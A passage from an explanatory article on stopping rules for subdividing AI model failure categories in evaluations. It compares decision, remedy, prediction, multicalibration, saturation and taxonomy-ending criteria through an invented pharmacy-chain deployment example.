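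Observing that failures cluster doesn't resolve the problem raised by the ugly duckling theorem, because finding clusters requires first deciding what makes two failures alike. Having a fixed use for the categories helps, because its purpose can guide that decision. A developer who groups failures by the fix they need has chosen which similarities count, which the theorem makes necessary, and has a reason for the choice.

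The reference class problem also remains for any single question. Even if the hospital knows that most of a model's failures involve tables, it still doesn't know whether to trust a particular answer. Uses also change over time. A law firm that begins to review contracts from a second country, or gives its model a new search tool, should expect kinds of failure that aren't on its old list.

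## Rules for deciding when to stop

Splitting has no natural end, so evaluators need a stopping rule, preferably fixed in advance, for when to add no more categories. Several such rules are in use, and they can lead to opposite decisions about the same category.

An invented example helps compare these rules. A pharmacy chain wants an AI model to answer its staff's questions about patients' documents. The model gets 200 of 2,000 test questions wrong, a failure rate of 10%. The chain blocks deployment for any category with a failure rate above 15%.

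### Whether a split would change a decision

Under the decision test, an evaluator stops when no plausible further split would change what anyone does. The evaluator lists the candidate splits, writes down what action would follow from each possible result, and drops every split whose results would all lead to the same action.

If the chain saw only the overall failure rate of 10%, it would deploy the model for everything. But a third of the questions concern scanned documents, and the model fails 28% of those (187 of 667) and only 1% of questions about typed documents (13 of 1,333). This split changes the decision, because the chain will now release the model only for typed documents. Splitting the scans again gives failure rates of 30% for handwritten pages (100 of 333) and 26% for printed ones (87 of 334). Both are above 15%, so the second split doesn't change the decision.

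Arithmetic can rule out some splits before anyone collects more data. If a category fails at rate r, a subgroup that makes up a share w of it can't fail at a rate higher than r / w. Typed documents fail 1% of the time, so a subgroup that fails more than 15% of the time would have to make up less than about 7% of them. If evaluators can't think of a kind of typed document that rare with a failure rate that high, they can stop splitting there.

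The evaluator should also weigh the cost of checking a subgroup against the expected cost of missing a problem. Suppose checking a suspicious subgroup costs $4,000 and overlooking a bad one would cost $100,000. The check is worth paying for if the subgroup has more than a 4% chance of being bad (4,000 / 100,000). This assumes the check includes enough items to detect a bad subgroup. With only 30 items, even a measured failure rate of 28% would leave it unclear whether the true rate is above 15%.

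The main weakness of the decision test is that the evaluator judges which splits are plausible. An evaluator who wants to finish can call any inconvenient split implausible, and one who thinks only about release will overlook splits that would help with repair. The test also works badly for a category whose failure rate is right at the limit. If scans failed exactly 15% of the time, almost any split would put one part above the limit and one below, mostly by chance.

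### Whether one fix serves the whole category

A developer who is repairing a model can stop splitting a category when one fix works for every kind of failure in it. The developer has to test the fix on each kind separately, because a fix that helps on average can still fail on some kinds.

Suppose a model fails 60 questions about dates, and its developer gives it a calendar tool:

| Kind of failure | Failures before | Still failing with the tool |
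|---|---|---|
| Miscounts days within one year | 20 | 1 |
| Miscounts days across two years | 20 | 1 |
| Misreads a date such as 03/04 | 20 | 19 |

The calendar tool removes 39 of the 60 failures, including nearly all the counting errors but almost none of the misreading errors. When a date is misread, the tool counts correctly from the wrong date. A single "date errors" category would hide this difference and make the tool look like a fairly good fix. The developer should separate misreading from counting, but has no reason to divide counting any further.

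Some failures disappear without any fix. A model that fails an item half of the time has a 50% chance of passing it on the next attempt, so the developer should also rerun the failed items without the tool. The developer should also run the tool on items that the model used to pass, in case the tool causes new mistakes.

The same reasoning can justify merging categories. In *How Students (Mis)understand Conditionals and Loops*, Eckert and Kautz (2026) classify the mistakes beginners make when reading programs. Earlier researchers had listed two separate errors: running the wrong block of code after checking a condition, and running a block whose condition is false. Eckert and Kautz merged them because both come from thinking that something other than the condition decides which block runs. A teacher would presumably correct both with the same explanation.

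The shared-remedy test is too easy to pass if the fix is very general. Refusing every question about dates would remove all 60 failures, so the developer has to count the useful answers that a fix also removes. A buyer who can't change the model has little use for this test.

### Whether a split improves predictions

Around 1970 the philosopher Wesley Salmon proposed an answer to the reference class problem, which was to use the failure rate of the broadest homogeneous class. A category is homogeneous if no attribute A divides it into parts with different rates, so that for every A

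P(failure | category and A) = P(failure | category).

An evaluator who must use the broadest homogeneous class has to divide a category that mixes different rates, but can't make divisions that leave the rate unchanged. Salmon allowed only attributes that someone could apply without knowing the outcome, because otherwise "questions the model gets wrong" would divide any category perfectly.

Nobody can check every attribute. Salmon therefore distinguished classes that really are homogeneous from those in which nobody knows of a relevant division. Held-out prediction turns the idea into a practical rule: stop when further splits don't improve the predictions. If the pharmacy chain knew the true failure rates, its average log-loss (where lower is better) would be:

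| Categories | Log-loss |
|---|---|
| All questions together | 0.3251 |
| Scanned, typed | 0.2350 |
| Handwritten, printed, typed | 0.2347 |

The first split improves predictions a lot and the second hardly at all. In practice the chain has to estimate the rates, and each extra rate estimated from n items adds about 1 / (2n) to the log-loss. Dividing the scans would therefore make predictions worse if the chain had fewer than about 500 of them. With 50,000 scans, the division would clearly improve predictions, although both parts would still be blocked. So this rule permits finer categories as the data grow, even if nobody needs them.

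An average over all items also gives little weight to rare categories, which is one reason seven dimensions predicted HarmBench results hardly better than three. Vasilescu, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2026) faced a similar problem in *A Taxonomy and Taxonomy-Guided Benchmark Reduction for Spreadsheet Tasks*. A full run of Microsoft's benchmark for spreadsheet agents took about four hours and cost about $1,000, so they looked for a few tasks that would predict the full score. But choosing tasks only for prediction can leave whole kinds of spreadsheet work untested.

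They solved this by picking the task that added the most variety among those that predicted nearly equally well. In an analysis with no missing results, allowing very slightly worse predictions raised the variety score of a ten-task set from 0.649 to 0.815. It also improved predictions for new versions of the agent in all three ways of testing them. Tasks chosen for variety alone predicted poorly. A category can therefore be worth covering even if it adds nothing measurable to prediction, and covering it may make predictions only slightly worse.

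### Fixing the list of subgroups in advance

Multicalibration, an idea from research on fair prediction, limits the search for further distinctions. The evaluator first fixes a list of subgroups, which may overlap, and then requires forecasts to be accurate in all of them. For every group G on the list and every forecast value v,

| P(failure | in G, forecast = v) − v | ≤ α,

where α is the largest error that the evaluator will accept.

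A forecast failure rate of 10% for every question is right for the pharmacy's test as a whole but 18 points too low for scans. The evaluator changes the forecasts to 28% for scans and 1% for typed documents, then checks the next group, such as questions in Spanish. If the failure rate for Spanish scans is 40%, the evaluator raises their forecast and checks all the groups again.

These corrections must end for the same reason Roth and Tolbert's do. Each lowers the average squared error by at least α² times the share of questions it affects. A constant forecast of 10% starts with an error of 0.09. If α is five percentage points and each correction affects at least 2% of the questions, each lowers the error by at least 0.00005, so there can be at most 1,800 corrections. The real number is normally far smaller, since separating scans from typed documents already removes 0.016 of the error.

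The evaluator stops when every group passes on fresh data, and starts again only if somebody adds a group to the list. The list can be long, but multicalibration doesn't protect groups that are unlisted or have too few items to check. It also concerns only the accuracy of the forecasts. If the evaluator correctly forecasts that the model will fail on 28% of scans, the chain still can't use the model for scans.

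### Whether new kinds of failure are still turning up

People who build categories by reading failed answers often stop at saturation, the point at which new cases stop producing new categories. The Good–Turing estimate, named after the mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing, measures how close they are. If N₁ categories have appeared exactly once among N failures, then

P(the next failure is of a new kind) ≈ N₁ / N.

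Suppose the pharmacy chain sorts its 200 failures and finds six categories with a single failure each. The chance that the next failure belongs to a new category is then about 6 / 200, or 3%, because each of those six failures would have belonged to a new category if it had come after the other 199.

The 3% estimate is uncertain. If four other categories appeared exactly twice, a standard approximation gives a 95% interval from zero to about 7%. The estimate is a share of failures, so it could belong to one missing category or to hundreds of tiny ones. A category that causes one failure in a thousand would be absent from a sample of 200 failures about 82% of the time.

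The estimate assumes independent draws from one fixed distribution, as *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) sets out. If all 200 failures came from questions in English, the 3% does not apply to questions in Spanish, where half of the failures might be new. It also does not apply after the model, tools or users change.

Labellers can also make the categories look saturated by putting every odd failure under "other". No category then appears only once, so the estimate falls to zero.

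Some automated methods stop after a run of cases that adds nothing new, much as the rubric method of Shen and colleagues stops after 15 rejected proposals. *Agentic Clustering* (Löwe and Silcock, 2026) describes one, TopicGPT, which stops reading when 200 texts in a row add no new topic. This rule can stop too early, because even if one text in 100 would still add a topic, a given run of 200 has a 13% chance of adding none. The chance of hitting such a run grows as the program reads more texts.

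The breadth of the topics can matter even more. Löwe and Silcock ran TopicGPT on banking questions that people had sorted into 77 kinds, without showing it examples from the answer key, and it produced five topics. Almost any new question fits one of five very broad topics, so such a list saturates early. (TopicGPT also merges topics at the end, which may have removed some.)

### Ending conditions for a taxonomy

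Researchers in information systems have a more formal procedure for building a taxonomy, a structured set of categories. In a method published in 2013, Nickerson and colleagues require the builders to fix the purpose and the ending conditions before they start. The objective conditions are mainly that every object examined has a place in the taxonomy, and that a full round of revision has added, merged and split nothing. The subjective conditions are that the taxonomy is:

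- concise, with few enough categories to be manageable
- robust, with enough categories to separate objects that differ in ways that matter
- comprehensive, covering everything within its scope
- extendible, with room for new categories
- explanatory, helping people to understand the objects as well as describing them.

Conciseness favours merging and robustness favours splitting, so the builders have to balance them according to the taxonomy's purpose.

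In *Tracing and Visualizing Human-ML/AI Collaborative Processes through Artifacts of Data Work*, Rogers and Crisan (2023) set their stopping conditions in advance and went through eight rounds of revision. They also required every category to contain at least one object, which prevents builders from adding categories only for symmetry.

Meeting the conditions doesn't guarantee that other people can use the categories. Eckert and Kautz also chose their conditions beforehand, including that no category may repeat another. Yet one of their categories covers students who think every block of code runs regardless of its condition, and another covers students who expect a block to run even though its condition is false. Many wrong answers could fit either category. Eckert and Kautz plan to have outside researchers sort students' exam answers into the taxonomy, which should expose such overlaps.

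Vasilescu and colleagues used Nickerson and colleagues' method to classify their spreadsheet tasks. They dropped file format as a dimension because nearly every task used the same one, and added data cleanliness after repeatedly finding tables with missing values. They stopped when they could classify every task on every dimension and judged that the taxonomy met the five subjective conditions.

These ending conditions do not determine how detailed the categories should be or how to define them. Vasilescu and colleagues tried four approaches to classifying tasks by type alone. Coding the wording of the instructions gave 12 themes, and automated clustering gave coarser groups. Product managers defined 20 kinds of skill in eight categories, and sorting by the purpose of the workbook gave 31 types. Each approach has advantages for some use.

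A catch-all category also makes it easy to classify everything. The language model that labelled the tasks tended to put anything that fitted nowhere else under "Formulas, Logic & Automation", which ended up with more than 400 of the 912 tasks in a public benchmark. The researchers checked a sample of labels by hand but didn't calculate how often two people would agree. An evaluator who uses these ending conditions should also cap the share of any catch-all category and require a minimum level of agreement between labellers on fresh cases.

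### Thresholds that a program can check

Two systems from 2026 that build taxonomies replace most of this judgement with numbers. *TaxCE* (Mukku, Nanda and Pyati, 2026) describes an Amazon program that sorts customer feedback. Löwe and Silcock built a system in which one language model directs several others that propose, merge and check categories. Both systems sort ordinary texts, but an evaluator could give them written descriptions of a model's failures.

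| | TaxCE | Agentic Clustering |
|---|---|---|
| Categories differ from one another | Score of at least 83, from the average dissimilarity of their embeddings | A language model finds no serious overlap |
| Categories cover the texts | At least 75% of extracted passages are close to some category | More than 85% of unseen texts fit some category |
| Categories fit closely | Average similarity of at least 74 out of 100 | Average confidence of at least 4 out of 5 in every category |
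| If the thresholds stay out of reach | Returns its result and flags it for review | Stops when the last two or three actions brought no improvement |

The coverage figures aren't directly comparable, because TaxCE measures distances between embeddings while the other system relies on a language model's judgement.

Mukku and colleagues chose their thresholds partly because experts liked the resulting taxonomies and partly because the program could reach them within three rounds. At least 95% of runs succeeded with these thresholds, but the success rate fell to 42% when the researchers raised all three by three points and to 8% when they raised them by five. The thresholds therefore reflect what the program can achieve as much as what a user needs. They also depend on the embedding model. With one alternative model, the closeness score on product reviews was 73.4, just below the required 74.

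The thresholds in Agentic Clustering don't determine how detailed the categories are. On question titles from 121 online forums, the system produced 35 categories without a target number. Given a range within 20% of the true number, it produced 117, and its agreement with the real forums rose from 0.18 to 0.46 on a scale where 1 is perfect. High coverage and confidence couldn't have prevented the coarse result, since items fit easily into broad categories. The user has to choose the level of detail, and the best guide is what the categories will be used for.

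Further checking also improved the categories little once the first draft was good. When Löwe and Silcock removed the stage that checks and revises the categories, average agreement fell by only 0.01. The stage corrected much more when the first draft came from smaller samples.

Both systems can finish with texts left unsorted, up to 15% in one and 25% in the other. Mukku and colleagues accept this because finding extremely rare topics brings diminishing returns. That is reasonable for product reviews, but not for a safety evaluation that has to find rare, severe failures.

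### Where the rules conflict

The rules disagree in predictable ways:

| Situation | Reason to stop | Reason to split |
|---|---|---|
| With 50,000 scans, handwriting fails 30% of the time and print 26%, so both stay blocked | Decision | Prediction |
| Two kinds of failure are equally common but need different fixes | Prediction | Shared remedy |
| One filter blocks both rude replies and overdose advice | Shared remedy | Decision |
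| New but harmless kinds of mistake keep appearing | Decision | Saturation |

In most of these conflicts, the evaluator should follow the decision test, as long as they count repairs as decisions. Better predictions and longer lists are useful only if they help someone act.

The conflict is sharpest for rare, severe harms. Suppose three of the pharmacy's 200 failures were answers that gave ten times the correct dose. Any one of these answers could kill someone, but three considerations still favour stopping. Merging them with other wrong numbers would hardly affect predictions, one fix might cover all wrong numbers, and a 3% chance of a new kind of failure looks close to saturation.

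The decision test has the opposite fault here, because an evaluator who applied it literally might never stop. If an overlooked danger would cost $10 million, even a 0.04% chance of finding one justifies a $4,000 check, and there will nearly always be another subgroup with a chance that high.

Splitting categories further also makes safety harder to demonstrate. By the rule of three, each kind of document would need about 300,000 trials with no dangerous doses to show that such doses occur in fewer than one answer in 100,000.

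Statistical estimates can reduce the number of trials, but they are least reliable where the evaluator needs them most. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) estimated rare-failure rates from batches of 1,024 labelled outputs, and its main method's estimates were mostly close to direct counts. The paper also tested importance sampling, which oversamples rare cases and then reweights them. Its estimates were badly wrong where the samples covered the failures least. Some were far below the count, and others were far above it because one rare failure dominated the result.

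When feasible testing can't show that a severe harm is rare enough, the evaluator should stop splitting categories and change the deployment. A safeguard that works for every kind of document, such as having a pharmacist approve each dose, makes many further distinctions unnecessary.

### A worked case

Before the test, the pharmacy chain writes down its 15% limit, the actions it can take (release, block or repair) and a list of 12 attributes to check, such as language and length. It also decides to count dangerous doses separately, even if there are only a few.

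The chain first deals with the three tenfold doses, which all came from handwritten notes with a faint decimal point. None came from typed documents, but with 1,333 clean answers, the chain can conclude only that the rate there is below about 0.2%. At 5,000 questions a week, that could still mean 11 dangerous answers. The chain looks for these with a program instead of dividing typed documents further. The program compares every dose with the maximum for the patient's age and weight, and sends anything higher to a pharmacist. It catches all 600 overdoses in a trial, so it probably misses fewer than 0.5%. If its misses are unrelated to the model's errors, at most about one dangerous answer in 90,000 gets through.

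The chain then applies the decision test, blocks scanned documents and considers whether typed documents could hide a subgroup with a high failure rate. The only candidate anyone can think of is tables of laboratory results, which make up 5% of typed documents. The model failed one of the 67 questions about these tables, so a true failure rate above 15% is very unlikely.

Next, the developer tries new text-recognition software on the failed scans. It fixes 75 of the 87 failures on printed pages but 15 of the 100 on handwriting. The chain therefore separates print from handwriting, which had not affected the release decision before. On 500 fresh questions of each kind, the model now fails 5% of the print questions and 27% of the handwriting questions. The chain releases the model for printed scans, with the same dose check, and keeps it blocked for handwritten ones.

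To test how well the three categories predict failure, the chain forecasts failure rates of 1%, 5% and 27% for them and compares these forecasts with results on new questions. It makes this comparison in every sufficiently large group defined by its 12 attributes. No group's failure rate differs from its forecast by more than five percentage points, so the chain adds no more categories.

The 3% saturation estimate doesn't apply to the released uses, because most of the 200 failures behind it came from scans read with the old software. Typed documents produced only 13 failures. If four of these were each the only one of their kind, the chance that the next failure on a typed document is a new kind is about 31%. Since the model fails 1% of these questions, new kinds of failure would affect about 0.3% of answers. Collecting another 100 failures would take about 10,000 questions. The chain decides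 to stop with an incomplete list, because staff see the original document beside each answer and can correct ordinary mistakes.

It records this reason together with the events that would reopen the question:

| Event | What the chain examines again |
|---|---|
| A new model or new text-recognition software | All failure rates, and whether the fixes still work |
| More than 2% of questions involve a new language, type of document or group of users | The list of attributes and the saturation estimate |
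| A limit stricter than 15% | The decision test for every released category |
| More than 5% of a month's failures fit no category | The definitions of the categories |
| A dangerous dose gets past the program | The release itself, immediately |
| Six months without any of these | The failure rates, on a fresh sample |

The last row is there because systems can change gradually, with no single event that stands out. Vasilescu and colleagues found that tasks selected with little recent history predicted the scores of much later agent versions poorly, sometimes worse than guessing the average score. They recommend selecting the tasks again as the agents change. The chain needs to set the numbers in its table before release, because staff who are used to the categories will be tempted to treat each failure that doesn't fit as an exception.
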